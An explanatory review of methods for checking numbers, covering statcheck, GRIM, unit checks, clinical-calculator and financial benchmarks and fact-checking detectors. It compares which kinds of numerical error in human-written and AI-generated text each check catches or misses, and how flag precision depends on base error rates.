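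Outside company accounts, there may be no record that specifies what a claim refers to. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, gives the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025". A solver can check the arithmetic once someone has chosen the population, the measure, the interval and the version of the data, but the survey found no formal method for making those choices.

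## Whether the checks carry over to scientific results

VeriFin can reject a wrong total for Apple because the company files a tagged value for every line and a rule for adding the lines up. A psychologist who reports that 28 people rated their mood at 5.19 on average files nothing comparable. The individual scores may never be published, and the formula behind a result depends on choices specific to the study, such as which participants to exclude. In most of science, the strictest check therefore lacks both the operands and the formula it needs.

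Some looser checks work without a filed record. Researchers have tried uncertainty measures and a token-level detector on science questions, where resampling a model's answers misses the errors it repeats. But those questions had known answers, unlike new scientific results.

Scientists also had their own checks long before models wrote papers. In place of the missing record, these checks use rules from statistics, whole-number arithmetic and physics that hold in every study.

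### Recomputing a p-value

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The 2.0 is the test statistic, which measures an effect against the random variation in the data. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program can recompute it without the data.

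A free program called statcheck does this by searching an article for results in the standard format, recalculating each p-value and comparing it with the printed one. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) explain how it handles the example above. The recalculated p-value is .055, which seems to contradict "p < .05". But a printed 2.0 could stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which allows p-values from .0498 to .0613, so statcheck accepts the result.

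It would reject "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001", which they give as an example of a typing error. For this kind of test, with 2 and 56 degrees of freedom,

p = (1 + 2F ÷ 56)^(−28).

If a misplaced decimal point turns an F of 12.03 into 1.203, the p-value computed from it changes from .00005 to .31. Statcheck detects this scale error using only the reported F, degrees of freedom and p-value. It can't identify which of the three is wrong, because an error in any of them would cause a conflict.

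Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 258,105 results from 16,695 psychology articles. At least one p-value was inconsistent in 49.6% of the articles, and in 12.9% an inconsistency changed whether a result counted as significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent, and 1.4% were inconsistent in a way that changed significance. The rates for articles are higher because an article typically had 11 p-values, and an inconsistency in any of them counted.

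Some of those inconsistencies are false alarms. In 49 articles that people had also checked by hand, statcheck flagged 7.2% of p-values, while the people found 4.3% to be wrong. Much of the gap came from p-values printed as .000, which statcheck rejects because a p-value can't be exactly zero. The rest came from p-values that researchers had deliberately adjusted for running several tests. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) is a complaint from a researcher whose paper statcheck had flagged for a similar reason. That researcher's paper gave corrected p-values next to uncorrected degrees of freedom, which was common practice, but it also contained five real typing errors among 720 numbers.

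*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research reforms, cites validation studies in which statcheck caught more than 83% of errors and passed more than 96% of correct results. If those rates were exactly 83% and 96%, and 43 of every 1,000 results contained errors, statcheck would catch about 36 errors and raise about 38 false alarms. A flag would be a good reason to recheck a result, but only about half of the flags would be correct.

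statcheck also read only 67.5% of the results that people had found in the 49 articles, partly because it skips tables. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that fills this gap. It can interpret the asterisks that mark significance in tables, and it tolerates differences of up to .02 unless they cross the line between significant and not significant.

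### Means that can't occur

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, needs only a mean and the number of scores. If 28 people each give a whole-number score, the mean is a whole number divided by 28. A total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of scores gives 5.19. The check takes one line of code:

```python
def possible(mean, n):  # mean to two decimals, n whole-number scores
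    return abs(round(mean * n) / n - mean) <= 0.005

possible(5.19, 28)  # False
possible(5.21, 28)  # True
```

The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 28 scores, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values from 5.00 to 5.99 are possible means, so a wrong mean chosen at random would fail 72% of the time. With 80 scores it would fail 20% of the time, and with 100 or more it would always pass. Averaging several questions per person has the same effect. If each of the 28 people answers four questions, there are 112 scores, so every wrong mean would pass.

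Real mistakes aren't random either. If a model summarises a study with two groups of 28 and reports one group's mean as the other's, it has made a selection error. The wrong figure always passes the check because it is still a mean of 28 scores.

*Statistical heartburn* reanalyzed four papers about pizza from a Cornell University lab using GRIM and GRIMMER, a related test for standard deviations. Most of the samples had fewer than 100 people, which suits both tests. The reanalysis accepted either way of rounding a value such as 0.125, so that a difference in rounding convention would not be treated as an error. A failed test shows that a number is wrong or that the paper describes the sample incorrectly. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, attributes most failures to carelessness rather than dishonesty.

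The statcheck and GRIM studies above covered only papers written by people, so the error rates they found can't be used to estimate how often a language model reports an impossible p-value or mean. The rules still apply regardless of who or what wrote the text.

### Units and dimensions

In physics, both sides of an equation must have the same dimensions, such as length or force. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) uses the example of buoyancy, where the upward force on an object in a fluid is the fluid's density times gravity times the volume the object displaces. A program can check this by representing each quantity as a list of powers, as *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) explains. Multiplying quantities means adding their lists:

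| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Gravity | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Volume | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The product has the dimensions of force, which are mass times length divided by time squared. If a model used the object's surface area rather than its volume, the power of length would be 0 instead of 1, and the check would fail.

A dimensional check can still miss an error of scale. The buoyant force on an object that displaces 2 litres of water is 1,000 × 9.8 × 0.002 = 19.6 newtons. If a model doesn't convert litres to cubic metres, it will get 19,600 newtons. Litres and cubic metres both measure volume, so the dimensions agree, and only a program that also tracks units would catch the error.

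A check on dimensions cannot catch an error in a pure number, such as the missing factor of 4π that *Sensemaking of physics equations* gives as an example. Percentages are also pure numbers, so the check would not catch any of the wrong growth rates for Apple's expenses.

Language models sometimes add quantities with different dimensions or convert units wrongly. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a set of physics problems for language models, has a separate category for these errors. But GPT-4o sorted the answers into categories, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a rule-based program would have caught the errors.

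### Clinical calculators and their faulty answer key

Medicine, like accounting, has many published formulas. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could apply 55 standard clinical calculators to written patient notes. A model has to find the right values in the note, apply the formula and, for most numerical scores, get within 5% of the reference answer. The benchmark tests figures that models write, not figures taken from papers.

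The reference answers in MedCalc-Bench came from a form of recomputation in which GPT-3.5 matched notes with calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and Python scripts did the arithmetic. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) separately found more than 20 errors in the calculators' code, described in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*.

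These mistakes make a good test of how far general rules can go:

| Mistake in the answer key | Would a general rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 apparently took a haemoglobin value for albumin, which gave an impossible level | Yes, a limit on possible levels |
| An insulin-resistance score multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing | Yes, a check that tracks units |
| A kidney-function formula for men used 0.7 instead of 0.9 | No, the units are the same |
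| A misspelled label meant that liver disease never added points | No, the lower score is still possible |
| A correction for high blood sugar was applied to a patient with low blood sugar | No, only a rule written for that formula |

Ye and colleagues built their new answer key by running Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each question, with web search and code, and normally keeping an answer if at least four runs gave it. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most contested cases without seeing either key. They agreed with the new answer on 37 and with the original on 10. Because these cases were chosen for being contested, neither rate applies to the whole benchmark, but the new key is clearly better. It was still wrong on about a quarter of these cases, and five runs of one model can easily make the same mistake.

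The faulty answer key had made models look worse than they were. Four leading models scored 62% to 69% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. A little of that gain may come from the tested models making the same mistakes as Gemini. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) has since used a corrected release of the benchmark.

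Krohn-Grimberghe's other experiment supports taking formulas from an outside source. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, got 51.9% of the answers right from memory and 81.5% when the prompt included the calculator's specification. With some added guidance, it still missed 198 of 1,100 questions, and GPT-5.2 with search and tools answered 140 of those correctly. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the remaining 58 misses to the model and 19 to the benchmark, and couldn't determine the cause of the other 10.

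The strict approach therefore carries over only partly to medicine. A registry of formulas is feasible, but it has to specify versions because several calculators have changed over the years. Identifying the operands is harder because nothing in a patient's note is tagged. One of the baseline model's main failures was taking values from the wrong hospital visit, which is like taking a figure from the wrong fiscal year.

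### Claims about tables in papers

A claim about a table in a paper is easier to check, because the table is a kind of record to check it against. *SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) contains about 1,200 expert-verified claims from scientific publications. The tables support 457 of the claims, refute 411 and don't contain enough information to settle 356. A checker that can only answer "supported" or "refuted" would therefore get that last group, 29% of the claims, wrong.

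Recomputation had mixed results on these claims in Du and colleagues' tests, and a wrong verdict alone doesn't show which step failed. Later datasets try to separate the steps. For *Table-Text Alignment* (2025), annotators rechecked SciTab's labels and marked the smallest set of cells needed to decide each claim, which left 372 usable claims. The marked cells help show whether a model chose the wrong operands or reasoned badly from the right ones. SciTab covers only computer science, and *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) adds tables from materials science, medicine and finance. These datasets measure how well models judge claims derived from papers, which may be easier or harder than judging figures that models produce.

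### Searching published papers for errors

Asking a model to read a whole paper requires no record or formula. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic test, a benchmark called SPOT with 91 errors from 83 recent papers, all acknowledged by the papers' own authors. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags matched a known one. Son and colleagues counted every other flag as false, which may be slightly harsh.

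SPOT is a weak test of numerical checking because only 22 of its errors involve mismatched values or misused statistics. Most of the others are faulty equations and duplicated images.

The models in that study are also old, and newer ones seem to do better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single model call would have caught more than half of 29 equation errors from SPOT, and compares this with the original 21.1%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because 21.1% is o3's rate for all kinds of error. On equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% of errors when given four attempts.

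Researchers can plant errors to get more test cases. *FLAWS* (2025) has 713 papers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 inserted a mistake that undermines a main claim. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors of many kinds in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions, such as removing the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

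However, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on those ten papers, and nobody checked whether the ones that didn't match a planted error were right. Other evidence suggests that false alarms can be very common. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Google's Gemma 3 answered yes for nearly all. Many papers contain errors, as statcheck's results suggest, but a check that flags almost everything doesn't help a reader decide which papers to distrust. In *To Err Is Human*, 83% of the checker's flags were confirmed, so a lower false-alarm rate is possible, at least for papers about AI.

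Someone who reads only the overall score of an AI review would miss errors mentioned in its comments. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted other parts of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the overall score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

Contradictions like these are relatively easy to plant and to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of an abstract with a 2.5-fold speed-up where the results section has 2.25. Another of its planted errors adds "p = 0.08" to a claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another. statcheck couldn't recompute that p-value without a test statistic, but a simple rule comparing 0.08 with 0.05 would flag it.

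### Papers written by AI agents

Those detection rates may not apply to papers by AI agents, because agents may make different mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people try to trace 256 numbers in agent-written papers back to the agents' files. Excluding settings and other numbers that weren't results, 158 were traceable and 53 had no proper support. Of those 53, 47 were real values from the wrong place and six appeared nowhere.

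General rules can miss some errors in scientific results. One paper gave its new method a fidelity of 0.9992, which was the score of the baseline it was meant to beat. Another reported a standard deviation as an average error. Both numbers are possible, so a rule that only looks for impossible values would miss them. In a third case, an agent reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching figure was a timing of 1.57 seconds. A unit check could catch that error, but only if it covered the log as well as the paper.

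Comparing a paper's numbers with each other catches some mix-ups without a log. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, identifies reporting different values for the same quantity as a typical failure, sometimes because the system had combined separate runs. The comparison can't catch a wrong value that is repeated throughout a paper.

Another check is to compare a figure with those in similar papers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection* (2026) tested this on 168 synthetic papers, 42 of which had planted errors. The check flagged 53 papers, including all 42. But the planted values were three to five times outside the normal range, so the test is weak evidence that the check would catch a slightly wrong value or one from the wrong run. The check might also flag a genuine discovery as an outlier.

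For agent-written papers, the missing record often exists because agents leave result files behind, and a checker with access can use them. It still has to match each number with the right experiment. Claude Opus 5.5, given the three best-matching entries for each number, accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' more cautious word-matching program accepted seven. Among numbers the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, 51 of them correctly.

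General rules can still catch errors that a check with access to the data misses. One of the two errors that Nguyen and Bagci's recipes missed was a rate of 19.6% that should have been 88 out of 446, or 19.7%. The recipe had used a different denominator. Since 87 out of 446 is 19.5%, no whole number of answers out of 446 gives 19.6%, and a GRIM-style test would have rejected the figure if the paper stated the 446. The other error, the miscounted data series, would still pass because 14 is a possible count.

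## Which kinds of numerical error each check misses

No check catches every kind of numerical error, so much of the dispute over the six approaches is about which errors are most common and how well each check finds them. Applying each check to the wrong answers about Apple shows which errors it should catch in principle. Studies have measured only about half of the combinations of check and error, and some of their results contradict these expectations.

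### The Apple answers one at a time

Apple's operating expenses rose 8.2% in fiscal 2025. Suppose a model gets this figure wrong, and each check that needs a source has Apple's annual report.

A model that answers 7.5% has divided the rise by the later year's total. It will probably make this mistake in every sample, so its answers will agree. A text detector has little basis for flagging 7.5%, because Apple prints the rise as 8%, and both 7.5% and the correct 8.2% round to that. A model that rereads the working, or a program that reruns it, will confirm that 4,684 ÷ 62,151 is 7.5%. To reject the answer, a check has to choose the denominator independently, as VeriFin does with a fixed formula. A program written from the filing, or a model solving the question again, will also reject 7.5% unless it makes the same mistake. A probe may flag the answer too, since Wang's probe had one of its largest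 advantages on errors of this kind.

The 4.8% answer uses the wrong year, and the 10.1% answer uses the wrong line. Sampling helps only if the model reads the table differently from one run to the next. A text detector may even find support for both answers, because Apple's table prints 5% and 10% for those entries. A model checking the answer has to notice which row and column the figures belong to. Rerunning the arithmetic confirms both answers. A program that looks up its own operands rejects both if it finds the right cells. VeriFin takes the year and the measure from the question, so the wrong answer can't influence the lookup. A probe may help, but Wang didn't separate wrong years from wrong lines.

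The −8.2% answer differs from the right one by a single character, which barely changes an embedding. A model that habitually subtracts the new figure from the old one will repeat the error in every sample, so comparing samples won't reveal it. A judge or a probe may notice it, and any program that calculates the rise will get a positive number and reject the answer. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), which describes a system for checking companies' own filings, includes a test of sign consistency, but a rule about signs alone wouldn't be enough here because a growth rate can be positive or negative.

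The answer 0.082% should be 8.2%. Some checks would miss this error because of how they compare numbers. Wang's rule for agreement between samples ignores factors of 100 and 1,000, so a model that alternated between 0.082% and 8.2% would count as unanimous. A program that ignored the same factors would accept 0.082%. VeriFin converts values to the requested unit before comparing them, so it would reject the answer. A text detector or a judge could catch the error because 0.082% clearly contradicts the 8% that Apple prints. A probe trained on Wang's labels would have learned to treat many such answers as correct.

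The 8.4% answer comes from a slip, which is likely to vary between samples and may leave traces that a probe can detect. It is hard to catch by reading because it also rounds to 8%. A judge that multiplies back gets 57,467 × 1.084 = 62,294, only 0.2% more than the actual total of 62,151, and may accept the answer. A program or solver rejects the answer if the tolerance is tight.

An invented figure like 11.3% should also vary between samples, unless the model learned a stock figure in training. Detectors and judges have a good chance of catching it because it contradicts the printed 8%. Programs and solvers reject it because they calculate 8.2%. A probe might detect that the model made little use of the source.

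A model that includes the cost of sales will answer 5.7%. It is likely to use the same definition in every sample, and a judge or programmer with the same misunderstanding will approve the result. A text detector could notice the conflict with the printed 8%, but only if it identifies both figures as measures of the same thing. VeriFin rejects 5.7% because it uses Apple's filed definition. It is unclear whether a probe could detect a wrong definition.

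A false claim can also contain no figure at all, such as "Apple's operating expenses grew more slowly than its revenue in fiscal 2025." Operating expenses grew 8.2%, while revenue grew 6.4%, from $391,035 million to $416,161 million. Checks that start by extracting a number, including VeriFin, have nothing to extract. Sampling, detectors, probes and judges can process the sentence but still need some way to tell that it is false. A program can test the claim once someone has translated it into the comparison 8.2% < 6.4%. But if the programmer includes the cost of sales in operating expenses, their growth falls to 5.7% and the program accepts the claim.

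### What studies have measured

In the table below, "caught" means a check found at least two thirds of the errors of that kind, and "missed" means it found fewer. For checks that only rank answers, an AUROC of 0.70 counts as caught, which is lenient. "Untested" means none of the studies covered here gives a separate result.

| Error | Model's own uncertainty | Text detector | Probe | Asking a model | Recomputation | Filed data and fixed rules |
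|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Caught in word problems: Ciosek and colleagues | Untested | Caught in short sums: Sun and colleagues | Caught by one model: Panda | Caught: *FinGround* | Caught, unsorted: Hall and colleagues |
| Wrong operation | Missed: Wang | Untested | Caught: Wang | Missed: Chen and colleagues | Untested | Caught, unsorted: Hall and colleagues |
| Wrong period or line | Missed: Wang | Caught when planted: Tan, Huang and Wu | Caught for two of three models: Wang | Caught: Chen and colleagues | Missed if the answer supplies the operands: Guan and colleagues | Caught, unsorted: Hall and colleagues |
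| Sign | Missed: Wang | Untested | Caught: Wang | Missed: Aarnes and Setty | Untested | Caught, unsorted: Hall and colleagues |
| Scale | Caught for one of two models: Wang | Untested | Caught: Wang | Untested | Untested | Caught, unsorted: Hall and colleagues |
| Near miss | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught: *FinGround* | Untested |
| Unsupported figure | Untested | Caught when planted: Tan, Huang and Wu | Untested | Caught: Chen and colleagues | Untested | Caught: Alfaqeeh and colleagues |
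| Wrong definition | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Missed in two cases: Nguyen and Bagci | Untested |
| Quantity implied in words | Untested | Missed: Li and Liu | Untested | Untested | Caught for words such as "most": Eida and colleagues | Untested |

Of the table's 54 cells, 25 are untested. The column for text detectors has the most gaps because most studies of trained detectors give one score for all numerical errors or for hallucinations in general. Chen and colleagues and Aarnes and Setty did test detectors by type of error, but those detectors were general models given a prompt, so their results belong in the column for asking a model.

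"Unsorted" means that VeriFin rejected every wrong total on which it gave a verdict, but Hall and colleagues didn't report the cause of each error. There were well over a thousand wrong totals from six models, so they probably included all the common causes. However, the questions asked for totals, and a model has more ways to choose the wrong formula when calculating a growth rate or a ratio.

Wang's results cover only wrong answers that a model repeated in all eight extra samples, which is the hardest case for measures of uncertainty. The results also don't separate arithmetic slips from wrong operations. The near-miss row is almost empty partly because many graders mark near misses as correct. Wang's grader does this for any answer within 2%, so its labels can't be used to train or test a probe on smaller errors.

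### Sampling and repeated mistakes

Sampling should miss an error that the model repeats. In Wang's data on questions about company filings, flagging every answer that at least one of the eight extra samples contradicts would miss 62% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, 44% of those from Gemma 2 9B and 13% of those from Llama 3.1 8B.

The rule has a low miss rate for Llama, but it would flag about 65% of all Llama's answers, and nearly half of those flagged would be right. For Qwen, it would flag 17% of answers, and about a third of those would be right. The repeated mistakes include every class of error that Wang defined, so a user can't assume that slips or sign errors will vary from run to run.

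### Small edits and large ones

Similarity scores compare meanings, so they should struggle to catch a wrong answer that differs from the right one by only a digit or a sign. Language models that read the source and give a verdict also struggle with wrong signs, but not generally with wrong digits.

Chen and colleagues' judge missed 6.8% of wrong numbers and 11.1% of wrong dates, but 26.4% of unsupported inferences and 38.2% of reasoning errors. Surprisingly, in five of the nine error categories, the errors it missed differed significantly more from the correct answer or the source than the errors it caught. The exact rates are uncertain because another table in the paper implies that the judge missed no date errors.

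Judges likely catch small edits more easily than faulty conclusions because they can compare an edit with a matching passage in the source, while a faulty conclusion may have no matching passage. The 7.5% figure for Apple is more like a faulty conclusion, because the filing doesn't state the exact rise. A judge's success with altered numbers is therefore weak evidence that it can check calculated ones.

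Chen and colleagues also built an improved judge that caught 98.9% of the wrong numbers and 94.7% of the reasoning errors. They instructed it to compare each answer with the question, the source and the correct answer, which a user who needed a judge wouldn't have.

Signs fit the expectation better, since the models that Aarnes and Setty tested caught most random replacements but often accepted a false minus sign.

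Larger models may still miss wrong definitions. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen3 models of several sizes to identify types of hallucination in Korean financial conversations. As model size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters, error rates fell for wrong numbers and altered modifiers but hardly changed for misunderstood financial terms. If that trend continues, misunderstood terms will make up a growing share of the errors these models miss.

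The number of errors missed also depends on how a model checks. Hall and colleagues compared their simple judge with two more elaborate methods on Qwen3-30B's answers about company totals. About 230 of those answers were wrong, and the simple judge accepted 87 of them. FinDVer, which gives a model ten retrieved passages and has it reason before giving a verdict, accepted 34. VerifierFC, which generates ten lines of reasoning and uses a trained model to pick the best, accepted 27, even though it ruled on only 29% of all the answers.

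### Programs and wrong operands

Rerunning a calculation can't reveal that its inputs are wrong. How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. Guan and colleagues sorted 190 wrong answers by AI agents that looked up financial data, and assigned each answer to its earliest cause:

| Cause | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
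| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that aren't comparable | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

Rerunning the arithmetic could find the mistakes in only the two answers in the bottom row. In one of the other cases, an agent calculated the share of Caterpillar's revenue that came from its Resource Industries segment. It divided by total company revenue and got 19.1%. Dividing by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which it had also retrieved, would have given 17.5%. Another agent used the wrong table for Walmart and reported that its foreign income fell 8.9%, when it had grown 65.6%.

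A language model assigned the categories in a single call and nobody checked its work, so the exact shares are doubtful. The evidence category is also broad. But the near absence of arithmetic errors agrees with the Tesseract Academy's finding that few wrong answers contain a false equation.

Arithmetic errors and wrong operations were more common in Wang's study, where computation errors made up 38% to 53% of the confident mistakes. Those models received the relevant excerpt with each question, whereas Guan and colleagues' agents had to find the data themselves. *FinanceReasoning* also found few errors in extracting numbers. Its easy and medium problems depended more on unit conversions, percentage formats, significant digits and signs, which a program can handle. Recomputation is therefore most useful when the model is given the right numbers.

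A program that finds its own operands can catch more errors, but the search introduces others. *FinGround* attributes 38% of its missed errors to values close to the correct one, 29% to chains of figures for which it found only part of the evidence, and 19% to claims that don't state their period. It caught about 71% of the close values, and most of those it missed were within 0.3 percentage points of the correct value, or within 2% for currency amounts. An answer of 8.4% for Apple falls in that range because it is 0.25 points above the exact rise of 8.15%.

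When VeriFin fails, it tends to reject correct answers, and Hall and colleagues traced some of these rejections to inconsistent sign conventions.

### Which calculations models get wrong

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, measured where numerical errors arise rather than how well a check finds them. They hid numbers in the management discussion sections of annual reports that large US companies filed in 2024. A model received the sentence with the gap, the sentences on either side and the report's tables, and had to restore the number. They sorted the hidden numbers into four types:

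- a direct lookup, which copies a single cell of a table
- a comparative calculation, which uses one measure in different periods or categories, such as the growth in Apple's expenses
- a bivariate calculation, which combines two measures, such as a profit margin
- a multivariate calculation, which needs three or more measures or several steps

Financial experts labelled a pilot set of 300 numbers from nine companies by hand. The main set had 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. The table gives error rates for the pilot set first, then the main set.

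| Model | Lookup | Comparative | Bivariate | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3%, 8% | 9%, 6% | 5%, 4% | 25%, 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4%, 3% | 7%, 17% | 18%, 6% | 63%, 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6%, 9% | 12%, 10% | 27%, 22% | 63%, 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34%, 65% | 64%, 59% | 68%, 47% | 100%, 90% |

The 17% for Claude Sonnet 4 may be a misprint, because the model's overall accuracy of 95.6% implies an error rate of about 4% on comparative calculations.

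Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity is the main influence on reliability. The pilot set mostly supports this, but in the main set Gemini and Llama made fewer errors on bivariate calculations than on lookups. The two sets together contain only 18 multivariate examples, too few for precise rates. In the main set, the type of each calculation was decided by a vote among the models that got it right, which is less dependable than the experts' labels.

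Lookups account for about two thirds of Gemini's errors in the main set because they are so common. A lookup has no arithmetic to rerun, so a check has to find the right cell.

*FAITH* also suggests that scale errors are more common than Wang's figure of 3% to 4% of confident mistakes implies. Correcting them would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%, so they accounted for about a third of its errors. A typical one was "$150" where the report had "$150 million". Wang's grader marks many of these errors as correct, so Wang's figure leaves them out.

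Rerunning a model's calculation can confirm a wrong answer. In one example, a property fund had bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and models had to work out the hidden price of the fund's share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, which a program repeating their calculation would have confirmed. But the venture had borrowed part of the money. A table listed an 18.1% ownership share in the property and put the matching share of its debt at $7.2 million, which implies a total debt of about $39.8 million. That leaves $22.3 million of equity, and 90% of it is $20.1 million, close to the reported $20.2 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out.

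These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. The selection of numbers also favoured three of them, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Zhang and colleagues kept a number in the main set only if all three judged that the report contained enough information to restore it.

### Invented amounts after financial training

Li and Liu's September 2026 study shows how training can change the errors a check has to catch. They took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained a second version on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and a third on those examples plus 500 financial questions and answers and 2,000 calculations. All three summarised the same 240 passages, 160 synthetic and 80 from real filings.

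Li and Liu sorted invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

| Level | Example | Original model | After financial text | After calculations too | Share the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 1.1% |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.8% | 34.6% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Quantity implied in words | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 45.7% |

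The three middle columns give the share of summaries that an automatic detector flagged. The last column compares the detector with two human annotators on a sample of summaries. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the third model at the top level, but its tables give 90.8%.

Most of the original model's 5.4% were false alarms. The model had copied real amounts from the filings, and the detector flagged them because of their currency format. Training therefore caused a larger increase than the one measured.

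One passage reported that a company's data centre revenue had grown 142%. The original model repeated that figure, but the second model changed it to 13% and added a revenue figure of USD 1.3 billion, which appeared nowhere in the passage. Searching the passage for each figure would have exposed both errors.

Comparing several samples might not have caught these invented amounts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the second model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the third's. If training has made one invented amount much more likely than any other, the model may repeat it in every sample. Li and Liu generated only one summary per passage, so they didn't test this.

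Training the model to calculate didn't teach it when to leave a number out. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of a set of financial sums right to within 1%, while the original got none. But adding calculations to the financial training text made the model invent amounts more often. The larger volume of training didn't cause this increase, because training on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone led to a rate of 64.6%. That figure is probably too low, since the model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space.

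The effect of financial training varies between models. In *FinChain*, which tested two financial models on 200 problems, Finance-Qwen introduced unsupported quantities in 34 and Fin-R1 in three. Sign errors were rare for all six models tested, with at most four each.

### Quantities without numbers

Li and Liu's detector was weak on quantities implied in words because it matches single words. It finds phrases about trends or states, takes the main word of each, such as "increased" or "stable", and flags the phrase if that word is missing from the source. A summary that wrongly says revenue increased will therefore pass if the source says costs increased, and a correct summary may fail if it uses a different word from the source.

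The detector can also miss false implied claims. If a passage contains absolute amounts, it counts an implied claim as an error only when the same summary also contains an invented amount. If a summary of Apple's income statement wrongly implied that expenses grew more slowly than revenue, and that were its only mistake, the detector would not flag it.

The original model's 17.9% rate is also misleading. It is the highest of the three, but Li and Liu inspected the flags by hand and found that nearly all of them marked faithful paraphrases. Anyone who compared the models by this measure alone would conclude that financial training had reduced the problem.

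People also find these claims hard to judge. Agreement between the two annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for amounts with a currency, 0.66 for amounts without one and 0.45 for implied quantities. The miss rates exclude cases where the annotators disagreed, so the 45.7% applies only to the clearer cases.

The 46.6% for amounts without a currency may be less serious than it looks. Nearly all of those misses were in summaries of passages with no amounts, where the trained models almost always invented an amount with a currency. The annotators also disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" should also count as an amount without a currency.

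A model can calculate a figure correctly but describe it with a word that implies a different quantity. In one of Guan and colleagues' cases, an agent calculated that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, and called this the majority. In another, an agent correctly added −27 and 21 to get −6 but then reported a $6 million increase in Citibank's pension expense. A check that compared only magnitudes would approve both answers.

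A program can check whether a "majority" is more than 50% and whether an "increase" is above zero. Programs rejected about 92% of the false statements of this kind in Eida and colleagues' tests. "Stable" and "modest" have no agreed cutoff, so someone has to choose one before a program can test them.

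## Whether test scores predict performance in use

A user can't tell from a check's test score alone how many of its warnings will be right in daily work. That also depends on how often the model makes mistakes, and newer models make fewer.

### The same detector on a better model

Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong figures and wrongly flags 6% of right ones. If *w* is the share of figures that are wrong, the share of flags that are right is

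0.90*w* ÷ (0.90*w* + 0.06(1 − *w*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 figures from four models with different error rates.

| Wrong figures | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Unflagged figures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 300 | 94% | 9.6% |
| 2,800 (28%) | 2,520 | 432 | 85% | 4.0% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 588 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 597 | 7% | 0.05% |

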